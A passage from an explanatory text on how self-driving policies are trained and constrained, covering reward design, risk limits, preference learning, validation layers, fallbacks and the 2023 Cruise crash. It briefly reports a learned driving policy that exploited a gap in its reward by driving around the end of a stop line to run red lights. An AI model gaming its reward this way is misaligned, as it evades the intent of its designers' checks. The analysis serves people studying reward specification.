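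Mobileye makes part of the selection explicit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object to minimising average error because a scenario of probability p adds at most an amount proportional to p to the average, even if the car fails in it every time. Their example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road. Their alternative is to minimise the average error in the worst scenario on a list:

min over θ of [ max over s of E( error in scenario s ) ]

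Here θ stands for the network's weights, s for a scenario that someone can describe in words, and E for the average over many variations of that scenario. An AI agent called Meteor looks through the network's failures and proposes descriptions of what they have in common, such as people whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes, or generates them, and checks whether the network fails in those too. If the network does fail, the scenes go into the training data.

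The list of scenarios is then a partial specification, since it names situations the car must handle well. But the error in each scenario is the distance from a correct answer, which must already be known. When a person's legs are hidden, the correct answer is that a person is there, whereas someone would first have to decide what the car should do with a pedestrian 12 m ahead and a motorcyclist in the other lane.

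## Training choices with rewards and human preferences

Demonstrations do not provide a correct answer in the case of the pedestrian and the motorcyclist, so developers need another way to specify which outcome is better. They can write a reward function, which is a formula that scores behaviour, or collect human judgments about which of several trajectories is best. Both methods usually start from a policy already trained on recordings of human driving.

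### How a reward changes a cloned policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out manoeuvres, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Trial and error would be dangerous on real roads, so it mostly takes place in simulation. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a common two-step sequence. The policy first learns quickly from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then refines it towards goals such as safety margins, which are hard to express as a correct answer for every scene.

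Suppose a cloned policy meets ten versions of the street emergency in a simulator, and each collision earns a reward of −1. It brakes in seven of them and hits the pedestrian every time. It swerves in the other three and hits a motorcyclist once. The average reward is −0.8, so each attempt that ends in a collision scores 0.2 below average, and each of the two swerves without a collision scores 0.8 above. The training program changes the network's weights to make those two swerves more likely and the other attempts less likely. After many rounds, the policy favours the manoeuvre with the higher average reward.

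The policy's training reflects how often swerves end badly in the simulator, but the policy is not given the probability p that a motorcyclist is in the half-hidden lane. The people who decide how often simulated motorcyclists appear behind parked vans therefore also influence the car's choice.

Developers often add a term that keeps the policy close to the one they started with. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the general form of the quantity to be maximised:

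E[ R(τ) ] − λ Ω(θ)

- τ is a behaviour that the policy tried, such as a trajectory, and R(τ) is its reward.
- Ω(θ) measures how far the new policy has moved from the original.
- λ sets how strongly training resists that movement.

### Exchange rates between harms

A reward function adds everything it scores into one number, so it always implies how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid another, even if its designers never considered the question. For example, the simplest collision penalty, 1 for any collision, counts all collisions as equally bad.

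In the street example, braking is certain to hit the pedestrian and brings a penalty of 1. Swerving brings an average penalty of p, so a policy that maximises this reward swerves whenever p is below 1. At p = 0.5, it swerves and causes an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times the 0.1 it would cause by braking. The hand-written planner that weighed expected harm stopped swerving at p = 0.125.

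Researchers still use flat penalties. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns a return of −5 to a planned 3.2-second stretch if the car hits anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. Mounting an empty pavement therefore gets the same penalty as running someone over, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to mount the pavement to avoid hitting a person.

Other designers make the penalty grow with speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a penalty of C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where C is a weight and v is the car's own speed in metres per second. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar formula. The table applies several penalties to the street example, assuming the car is still travelling at 50 km/h when it reaches the motorcyclist.

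| Penalty for a collision | Hitting the pedestrian | Hitting the motorcyclist | Car swerves when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the speed at which the two meet | 45 | 772 | 0.06 |
| Harm, as in the planner example | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 1 + 0.1 × the car's own speed | 1.67 | 2.39 | 0.70 |
| 1 for any collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four formulas seem like reasonable ways to discourage crashes, and in ordinary traffic they might produce similar driving. For example, in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated road users with a flat penalty. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles in a scene. Each agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, and could continue after either.

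An agent that hit someone and still arrived therefore earned 0.25, more than the zero it would have earned by staying put. Yet in 10,000 unseen scenes, the agents reached 99.8 per cent of their goals, with an average collision rate of 0.44 per cent. The scenes came from recordings in which human road users had reached the same goals, so a safe route nearly always existed, and the agents could avoid collisions without losing reward. The exchange rate between harms affects the choice only when there is no safe route, so good results in ordinary scenes give little evidence that the exchange rate is sensible.

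### Checking a reward before training

A developer can look for bad trade-offs in a reward function without training a policy, by calculating the reward for a few simple outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight such sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They found 19 papers and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the main calculations.

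The first comparison is between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crashing car higher because the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing.

The next check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let A be the crash, B staying parked and C a successful trip, and let G be the total reward for each. A policy that completes the trip with probability s is exactly as good as staying parked when

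G(B) = s × G(C) + (1 − s) × G(A)

Knox and colleagues solved this for s and converted it to kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, but the rest were for road driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for American drivers. If a 10 km trip earns a reward of 1, and a car that crashes more often than those drivers do should stay parked, then by the same calculation the penalty for a crash must be about 80,000.

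Designers have a practical reason to avoid such large penalties, which would teach a policy that still drives badly that its best option is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that is already good. Cloning provides such a policy, so this reason for lenient penalties is weaker for a car that has first learned from demonstrations.

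Many reward functions also encourage a way of driving instead of a result. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the middle of its lane or penalising any overlap with the oncoming lane. These terms speed up learning, but in an emergency they act like the lane penalty in a hand-written cost function, and a designer who added them to improve the steering may not have considered that effect. Knox and colleagues advise keeping such terms separate from the reward that defines the task.

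In all eight papers for which an account of the design process was obtained, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove in a way they liked. This method catches obvious failures, such as a car that circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. But it tunes the weights to the scenes the researchers happened to watch, few of which will include both a pedestrian and a motorcyclist.

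Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit for the terms of a reward function. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A reward function that covers both safety and fuel use trades one against the other even without prices, and using money makes that trade more open, though some people will dislike it. Breaking the law is harder to price, because the penalties include fines, lost time and perhaps imprisonment, and they leave out the costs to everyone else.

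### Training under a limit on risk

Developers can set a limit on risk instead of choosing how heavily to penalize it. Li and Okhrin (2025) did this in *Learning to Drive Ethically* with a system called EthicAR. Its cost function measures risk the same way as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner and combines the same Bayes, equality and maximin terms, but it doesn't give less weight to the risk faced by people who caused the danger.

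The policy collects ordinary rewards for speed, progress and arrival. Training maximises the total reward J while keeping the expected total cost D at or below a limit η. The program does this by searching for

max over policies, min over μ ≥ 0, of [ J − μ (D − η) ]

Here μ sets how heavily training penalizes risk. While D exceeds the limit, the program raises μ, which makes risky driving less rewarding, and it lowers μ when D falls below the limit. Engineers therefore set the acceptable amount of risk, and training finds the penalty that achieves it. The weights inside the cost function still determine how much risk to one person counts relative to risk to another.

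Li and Okhrin trained their agents in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings and tested them on 75 others. The agents received accurate positions and speeds for everyone nearby, so the test did not involve perception errors. High-risk moments were rare even in simulation, so the training program oversampled them by replaying them more often.

The comparison included a standard agent with no risk term and an agent whose reward subtracted the risk cost. The team also trained a selfish EthicAR that counted only the risk to its own car. The table shows the average risks under the strictest limit, 0.6, which applied only to the EthicAR agents.

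| Agent | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR, own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting everyone's risk reduced the danger to others by about four fifths and also made the car safer. In one scene, on a two-way road with a queue in the oncoming lane, the standard agent squeezed past a cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. In another, the standard agent came within 0.4 seconds of colliding with a car turning left across its path.

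The advantage over the standard agent is large, but the measure favours EthicAR because Li and Okhrin tested the agents on the same risk formula they used in training. The differences among the risk-aware agents are less certain. EthicAR's risk to others had a standard deviation of 0.074, larger than its average. With the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish version was slightly safer for its own car than the ethical one. Tightening that limit to 0.75 raised the selfish version's risk to others from 0.119 to 0.157, and the strictest limit then lowered it.

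Stating a limit also did not ensure training would meet it. Li and Okhrin report that only the full system settled below the limit of 1.0 during training. A version without the replay of risky moments and one without a memory of the last few time steps both kept exceeding it.

Li and Okhrin describe their test scenes as ethical dilemmas in everyday traffic. The scenes are norm conflicts that EthicAR could resolve by waiting. The limit would only loosely constrain choices in forced-harm dilemmas, because it applies to expected cost, and these emergencies are too rare to affect it much.

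EthicAR's ordinary reward also weighs outcomes oddly. It gives 25 points for arriving, deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle, and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. If the software classed the motorcycle as a vehicle, these penalties alone would make the car swerve into a motorcyclist in plain view, because it would lose 10 points rather than 15. The risk cost would favour braking, so the outcome would depend on whether the penalties or the risk cost had more influence after training.

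### Turning safety scores into preferences

A reward gives every trajectory a number, but training can also use comparisons between trajectories. DriveDPO, the method that Shang and colleagues developed, produces these comparisons automatically. A simulator first scores each of the 8,192 trajectories the network can choose from:

score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC if it leaves the drivable area.
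- EP measures progress along the route.
- TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time between itself and a possible collision.
- C measures comfort.

In the first stage of training, the network learns to give high probability to trajectories that score well and lie close to the human driver's path. This stage alone gives the NAVSIM score of 88.8. A network trained on safety scores without imitation reached 87.2. It made more progress along the route than the network trained on both, but caused more collisions, and Shang and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive.

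The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from the training of language models. For each scene, the program draws 1,024 trajectories from the policy and picks two. The preferred one, a₊, has the best combination of safety and similarity to the human. The rejected one, a₋, is the trajectory closest to the human's path among those with a safety score below 0.3. Training then minimises

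−log σ( β [ log( π(a₊) / π₀(a₊) ) − log( π(a₋) / π₀(a₋) ) ] )

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the old policy from before this stage, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity falls when the new policy makes the preferred trajectory more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the old policy did.

Preference training works better when the rejected trajectory looks human. A wild swerve into a wall is easy to reject, but imitation overlooks errors such as following the human's path almost exactly and clipping a parked car. Comparing the best trajectory with the worst raised the benchmark score from 88.8 to 89.3, and comparing it with a human-like but unsafe one instead raised the score to 90.0. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.9 to 98.5. These gains are modest. In a separate test with traffic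 that reacted to the car, the method completed 30.6 per cent of routes successfully, barely more than the 30.0 per cent of an older method.

DriveDPO would learn almost nothing from a forced-harm dilemma. If every sampled trajectory causes a serious collision and scores close to zero, only similarity to the human driver distinguishes them. The most human-like trajectory is then selected as the preferred one, and the rule for choosing rejected trajectories selects it too. The preferred and rejected terms cancel, so the car's behavior doesn't change.

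Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed formula cannot capture every risk. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead criticizes strict pairs for wasting the information in unpaired trajectories. Its method uses each trajectory separately, but the preferences can still be only as good as the scores they are based on.

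### People as raters

Human judgment can cover things that a formula omits. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual driving clips, some of which include human ratings of alternative trajectories. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for difficult scenes, and people then kept only the unusual ones. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, about 0.03 per cent of the driving remained.

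For each rated clip, a person finds the moment when the problem first becomes visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, and software reduces them to a varied shortlist, usually of fewer than 12. The rater selects three, at least one of which must be appropriate, and scores each from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

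These deductions are another exchange rate, because a safety fault and a legal fault each carry a 2-point deduction. Crossing a solid line into an empty lane could therefore lose as many points as braking too late to avoid a pedestrian. The discretionary deductions may correct this, but a developer cannot tell from the scoring rules by how much.

Raters can also see what the other road users did next, which helps them judge whether a trajectory would have caused a collision but hides the uncertainty the car faced. A swerve into a half-hidden lane looks fine if the recording shows that no motorcyclist was there, so such ratings can have the same flaw as demonstrations selected because nobody was hurt.

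Few of the clips can show a forced-harm dilemma, because at least one of the three trajectories in each clip must score 6 or more, the minimum for safe and feasible driving. The ratings are better suited to norm conflicts, such as whether to squeeze past a bus or wait behind it.

Xu and colleagues score a new trajectory by comparing it with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the new trajectory earns a rated one's full score at 3 seconds if it is within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise. The margins at 5 seconds are wider. Outside these margins, the score drops quickly but never below 4. The new trajectory's score comes from its best match among the three.

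Such margins are too coarse for the street emergency. At 44 km/h, prompt braking stops the car just short of the pedestrian. If the car braked a quarter of a second later, it would hit the pedestrian and stop 3 m further on than that, but still earn the same score.

Developers have nevertheless used this score as a reward. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, after closing two loopholes. They checked every second, because a policy could drift between the original checks at 3 and 5 seconds. They also replaced the best match with a weighted average, because a policy could learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest.

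They also found that a cloned policy's attempts in one scene tend to be slight variations of one manoeuvre. The ratings then hardly differ, so they give training little basis for favouring one attempt over another. If a policy swerves in 1 per cent of attempts, a set of 16 has only about a 15 per cent chance of including a swerve, however high the reward for swerving might be. Lu and colleagues therefore made the policy try each of eight kinds of manoeuvre twice in every scene, including lane changes, accelerating and slowing down.

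Training on 338 rated scenes raised the policy's average score on 100 others from 7.7 to 8.2. The human drivers' recorded trajectories score 8.13 on this measure. The gain across all 438 scenes was about 1.3 points, which means that much of the improvement on the training scenes did not carry over to new ones.

### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct attempt to train choices between victims on human preferences. It describes a component that takes over from the normal driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The component can keep to its course, swerve left or swerve right. Most drivers try to slow the car to reduce the harm, but the component cannot, because the team blocked braking and accelerating.

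The team wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers describing features such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. They trained on 160 scenarios and tested on the other 40. Each scenario had two labels, set by a written codebook. The utilitarian label was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which was left in 100 scenarios, straight in 60 and right in 40. The Kantian label was always straight, on the principle that a car must not use anyone as a means to save others.

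Two college-level raters with no training in ethics then compared pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. Mbrice and colleagues used these answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgments, with the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( R(A) − R(B) )

R is the score the model gives to a trajectory. If raters prefer A three times out of four, A's score should be higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The policy's total reward was 0.7 times this learned score plus 0.3 times a hand-written base reward.

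After two million training steps, the policy matched the utilitarian label in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5 per cent). Always swerving left would match it in half of the 200 scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human judgments and trained the policy directly on the written reward, it matched the label in up to 90.3 per cent of cases. That percentage does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40, so the two figures may come from different sets of scenarios. The policy also learned to drive straight on under the Kantian label, but because the answer never varied, they treat this only as a check that the training software worked.

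They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference faithfully. They report that in about half the scenarios the policy chose self-sacrifice instead of minimising casualties. Their explanation is plausible, because psychologists have often found that people judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from a failure to act.

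But the policy's choices fit it poorly. Across all 200 scenarios, the policy never swerved left, although that was the most common correct action, yet it did swerve right. A dislike of intervening should discourage swerving in either direction. Self-sacrifice could explain the difference if swerving right usually endangered the passengers, but the paper does not show that it did.

A poor reward model could produce the same pattern. Two people's answers to a limited set of comparisons reflect a lot of individual taste and chance, and a network can fit these instead of a general preference. The training curves support this explanation, because the learned reward levelled off while the real outcome kept getting worse. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this in a caption to overfitting to noise in the preferences, and they also accept that their finding concerns these two raters and may not hold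 for others.

Larger experiments give further reason for caution about inferring a general human preference for inaction. Participants in Bergmann and colleagues' virtual-reality study usually hit one person to save several, even when the one person was on the pavement.

The shortfall against the 50 per cent baseline alone is weak evidence, since a policy that was right half the time would match 17 or fewer of 40 cases in about one test in five. The gap to 90.3 per cent and the absence of left swerves are harder to attribute to chance. Something went wrong when human judgments were added to the training, but the experiment cannot show whether the raters rejected the utilitarian rule or the reward model misrepresented them. It would help to know how often the raters preferred each action and how well the reward model predicted comparisons left out of its training, but Mbrice and colleagues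 report neither.

A larger panel would make the reward model more reliable, but it would not make the panel's preferences right. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the correct one. Their sanity checks still apply to a learned reward, so a developer could at least test whether the model scores a crash above staying parked.

### From a stated reward to a choice

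Rewards, risk limits and rating rules are specifications that outsiders can read and dispute. A regulator could see that a flat penalty ignores the severity of a crash and ask for a different one, which is much harder to do with a collection of demonstrations. Sisask and colleagues add another form of control by giving the policy the penalty weights as inputs. In training, some simulated drivers have a high collision weight and others have a very low one. An engineer can then change the weight to get a different driving style without retraining the network.

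But a reward determines the choice only if training finds the policy with the highest reward, and developers often prevent this on purpose by keeping the policy near the original. Take the flat penalty at p = 0.5 and a cloned policy that brakes with a probability of 70 per cent. If Ω is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, the best policy is

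π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/λ)

where π₀(a) is the probability the original policy gave to action a, and R(a) is the action's average reward.

| λ | Probability of braking | Probability of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% |

With the same reward in all three cases, a car that takes the most probable action brakes in the first and swerves in the other two. To predict its choice, an observer would need to know λ and the original policy's action probabilities as well as the reward.

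A policy can also satisfy a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing a stop line while the light was red. Each line covered only the lane entering the junction. When they tested one policy in another simulator, it sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without the penalty it had learned to avoid.

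This accounted for 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others happened because the two simulators defined the offence differently. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the line on red, while the test simulator also counted cars that had already crossed the line but were not fully inside the junction when the light changed.

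## Hand-written checks and fallbacks around a learned policy

The policy that drove around the end of a stop line exploited a gap in its reward, and developers cannot be sure that training will close every such gap. Many therefore add a validation layer, which checks each plan before the car follows it. This layer could keep a car out of the oncoming lane at a red light, whatever its network had learned.

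The combined design runs through four steps many times a second:

1. The learned policy proposes one or more trajectories.
2. The validation layer tests each of them against limits set by physics and traffic law.
3. If a trajectory fails, another replaces it, such as the next one on the network's list.
4. If no trajectory passes in time, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre, for example braking in its lane.

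Let gₖ(τ) be the quantity that test k measures for trajectory τ, and Lₖ the limit. The layer accepts τ only if

gₖ(τ) ≤ Lₖ for every k

The layer rejects a plan that fails even one check, whereas in a cost function a good score on one term can make up for a bad score on another. The layer also doesn't account for how badly a plan fails. It treats a trajectory that grazes someone's sleeve the same as one that runs them over, because both fail the collision test.

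### What the layer can check

Waymo says it can check its network's plans because the network outputs objects and road features in a structured form. A program can use that output to calculate the gap between a planned path and a pedestrian, which it cannot do from the network's internal numbers.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, says the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques.

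Some of the layer's checks depend on more than written rules. Anyone can work out whether a plan exceeds a written braking limit, but whether the plan risks a collision depends on where a pedestrian goes next. If a neural network forecasts the pedestrian's movement, the result of the collision check is only as predictable as that forecast.

A check is also less useful if it shares the faults of what it checks. Suppose one in 10,000 of a network's proposed plans is dangerous, and the check misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, one plan in a million is dangerous and gets through. But suppose half the dangerous plans arise because a pedestrian is missing from an object list that both the network and the check use. The check then passes all of those, and about one plan in 20,000 is dangerous and gets through.

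Waymo's validation layer is probably not fully independent, although the company describes it that way. According to Waymo's December 2025 account, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Neither account specifies what the car does after a rejection.

Mobileye relies more openly on written rules. Its *Compound AI* presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the company's formal model of careful driving, as a set of principles the system does not need to learn. Mobileye also uses several kinds of sensor and overlapping algorithms, so that one can compensate if another fails.

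Mobileye also has a slower reasoning component. According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, it changes the planner's priorities, for example by making it more cautious or less willing to overtake. It does not check plans. Such a component could slow the car beside a parked van, but it runs too slowly to help much in the last second before a collision. Wayve has not published enough about its "safety expert sub-system" for a comparison.

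### When every plan fails

Suppose a car with a validation layer meets the street emergency, with the pedestrian 12 m ahead and a 15 per cent chance of hitting a motorcyclist in the half-hidden lane. This invented layer allows a plan only if it needs no more than 8 m/s² of grip from the tyres, carries no more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision, and stays out of the oncoming lane unless the sensors show it clear for 60 m. The network proposes three trajectories.

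| Plan | Grip needed | Chance of a collision | Enters the half-hidden lane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | 8 m/s² | About 100% (pedestrian) | No | Rejected |
| Swerve without braking | 6 m/s² | 15% (motorcyclist) | Yes | Rejected |
| Swerve and brake hard | 10 m/s² | Not calculated | Yes | Rejected |

The last plan is physically impossible, because braking at 8 m/s² while steering at 6 m/s² needs √(8² + 6²) = 10 m/s² of grip. The other two plans are possible, but both break a limit, so the car carries out its fallback manoeuvre.

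If the fallback is to brake as hard as possible in the lane, the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. It would do the same whether the chance of hitting a motorcyclist were 2 per cent or 60 per cent, as long as the lane remained half hidden. In a forced-harm dilemma, the simplest written rule in the car may therefore determine who gets hurt, rather than the policy trained on demonstrations, rewards and preferences.

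That makes the choice easy to predict. An observer who knows the limits and the fallback needs to know only one thing about the network, that it will find no acceptable plan. But engineers write such fallbacks mainly for a car that has lost some of its abilities, and braking in the lane suits that purpose because it needs no map and hardly any steering. They did not design the rule to weigh a pedestrian against a motorcyclist. At a 2 per cent chance of hitting the motorcyclist, the fallback brakes even though the hand-written planner's harm score is 0.1 for braking and 0.016 for swerving.

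Rejecting a plan can make the outcome worse. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h, whereas the rejected plan would have reduced its speed to 24 km/h. Trying replacement plans also takes time. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m during another 0.1 seconds of searching, and then hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h despite braking hard.

The layer will sometimes reject a good plan, so developers still have a reason to prefer a gentle fallback and a second attempt at planning. If a car makes ten plans a second and the layer wrongly rejects one in a million, it does so about once every 28 hours of driving. A full emergency stop each time would risk rear-end collisions. Developers could loosen the limits instead, but the layer would then also let through a larger number of dangerous plans.

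The fallback does not decide every forced-harm dilemma, even in a car with a strict layer:

- The limits may concern the car's conduct and not the outcome. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires the car to brake when the gap ahead becomes unsafe, so a layer built on it could accept the braking plan even though a collision will follow.
- The car may fail to detect the danger. If the software took the half-hidden lane for an empty one, the swerve would pass all three tests.
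- The network may find an option that the example leaves out, such as braking while moving slightly to one side within the lane.
- The layer may rank the plans instead of rejecting them.

### Layers that rank

A ranking system gives every candidate a score and takes the highest. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes this rule as

τ* = arg max s(τ, o)

where o is what the sensors observe and s is the score. The rule returns a trajectory however bad the candidates are, so the car never needs a fallback because its options are poor. In a dilemma, the choice then depends on what the score measures.

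Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, describe such a system from Seoul National University. It starts with 256 typical trajectories taken from recorded driving and keeps the 128 that look most promising. For each of these, the network predicts how the surrounding road users would move if the car took that path. It then estimates pᵢ(h), the probability that the car stays clear of road user i at time step h, for each half-second of the next four seconds. Multiplying all the estimates gives the collision score:

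P = ∏ᵢ ∏ₕ pᵢ(h)

A similar product measures whether the car stays on the drivable surface. The system adds weighted logarithms of these and other scores, including comfort, progress and similarity to human driving, and picks the trajectory with the highest total.

On the NAVSIM benchmark, the system's plans led to 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes, and it scored 91.6 overall, compared with 90.0 for DriveDPO. In a simulator where traffic reacts to the car, it completed 42.4 per cent of routes successfully, compared with 30.6 per cent for DriveDPO. The separate estimates for each road user raised the NAVSIM collision score from 99.2 to 99.5, a real improvement on ordinary scenes, most of which have a safe option.

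The street emergency has none. Suppose the system gives the braking plan a 2 per cent chance of avoiding the pedestrian, and the swerve an 85 per cent chance of avoiding a motorcyclist who is in view. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by ln(0.85/0.02) ≈ 3.7 in favour of swerving. If 70 per cent of drivers brake, the score for similarity to human driving might add ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.8 in favour of braking. If the two scores have equal weight and the other scores are similar, the car swerves.

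The hand-written planner brakes at the same odds because it counts the head-on collision as eight times as harmful. Kim and colleagues' score has no term for how badly a collision would hurt someone. The collision product also covers only road users that the car has detected, so a motorcyclist hidden behind the van would not lower it.

With this technique, "the car shows its work", as The Next Web writes, but only in part. After a crash, an engineer could look up which road user the system rated as at risk and when, and these estimates do affect the choice. It would remain unclear why the network estimated 85 per cent rather than 60. Kim and colleagues call the scores proxy measures, not formal safety guarantees.

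Turning such a score into a strict limit would also be difficult. On a busy street with 20 road users, a 99 per cent chance of staying clear of each one at each of the eight steps gives a product of 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 0.2. The low product does not affect a ranking if all the candidates share the same small risks. But a layer that rejected every plan with a product below 0.9 would reject every candidate and stop the car.

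Some systems filter trajectories before ranking them. *DiffVLA++* (2025), a competition entry, discards trajectories that leave the drivable area and ranks the rest by a weighted sum, in which avoiding a collision has a weight of 4 and driving in the correct direction has a weight of 6. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving into an empty oncoming lane, the swerve might score zero for direction and full marks for avoiding a collision, while braking scores the reverse. Braking would then win by about 6 points to 4, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

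The team chose these weights by experiment, presumably because they worked well on the competition's scenes. Two ranking systems that perform well in ordinary traffic can therefore make opposite choices in the street emergency, without anyone having intended either choice.

### Cruise's fallbacks

The best public description of a set of fallback manoeuvres is in a partly redacted technical analysis that Exponent, an engineering consultancy, wrote for a crash investigation. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, released the analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). The analysis lists five "degraded states", which determine what the car does when its equipment fails.

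| State | Malfunction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep driving for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts the car's ability to drive at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering to a safe place |
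| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

These responses depend on the condition of the car, not on who is in front of it. Cruise had separate rules for what the car should do after a collision. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was.

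Pulling over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The industry standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if a lower risk is possible.

### The San Francisco crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian walking against the signal had passed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 35 km/h, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 30 km/h.

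Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published, found that the robotaxi could have missed her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the missed warnings. The robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's path. The timings are compatible with both views, because even if the impact was unavoidable by the time she landed, a car that had slowed when she stopped in the next lane would have hit her less hard or not at all.

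The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over as a fallback and dragged her roughly 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Two errors led to this manoeuvre. The collision software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and concluded that something had hit the car's side, and the rule for a side impact was to pull over. If it had identified the collision correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car's map also had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car was already in that lane, where the rule would have allowed it to stop.

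A different fallback, a rule for faulty equipment, ended the dragging and limited the injuries that the rule for collisions had made worse. The pedestrian's body held the car back, and one of the rear wheels turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated the mismatch as an equipment fault, entered a degraded state and stopped the car. Without that stop, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

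Anyone who knew the car's rules could have predicted that it would pull over after a side impact. But someone who knew only that it had just run over a pedestrian would have predicted that it would stay still. That prediction would have failed because the car mistook the collision for a side impact, even though the rule worked as written. Knowing a simple fallback rule, like knowing a readable cost function, isn't enough to predict what a car will do if the inputs come from complicated perception software.

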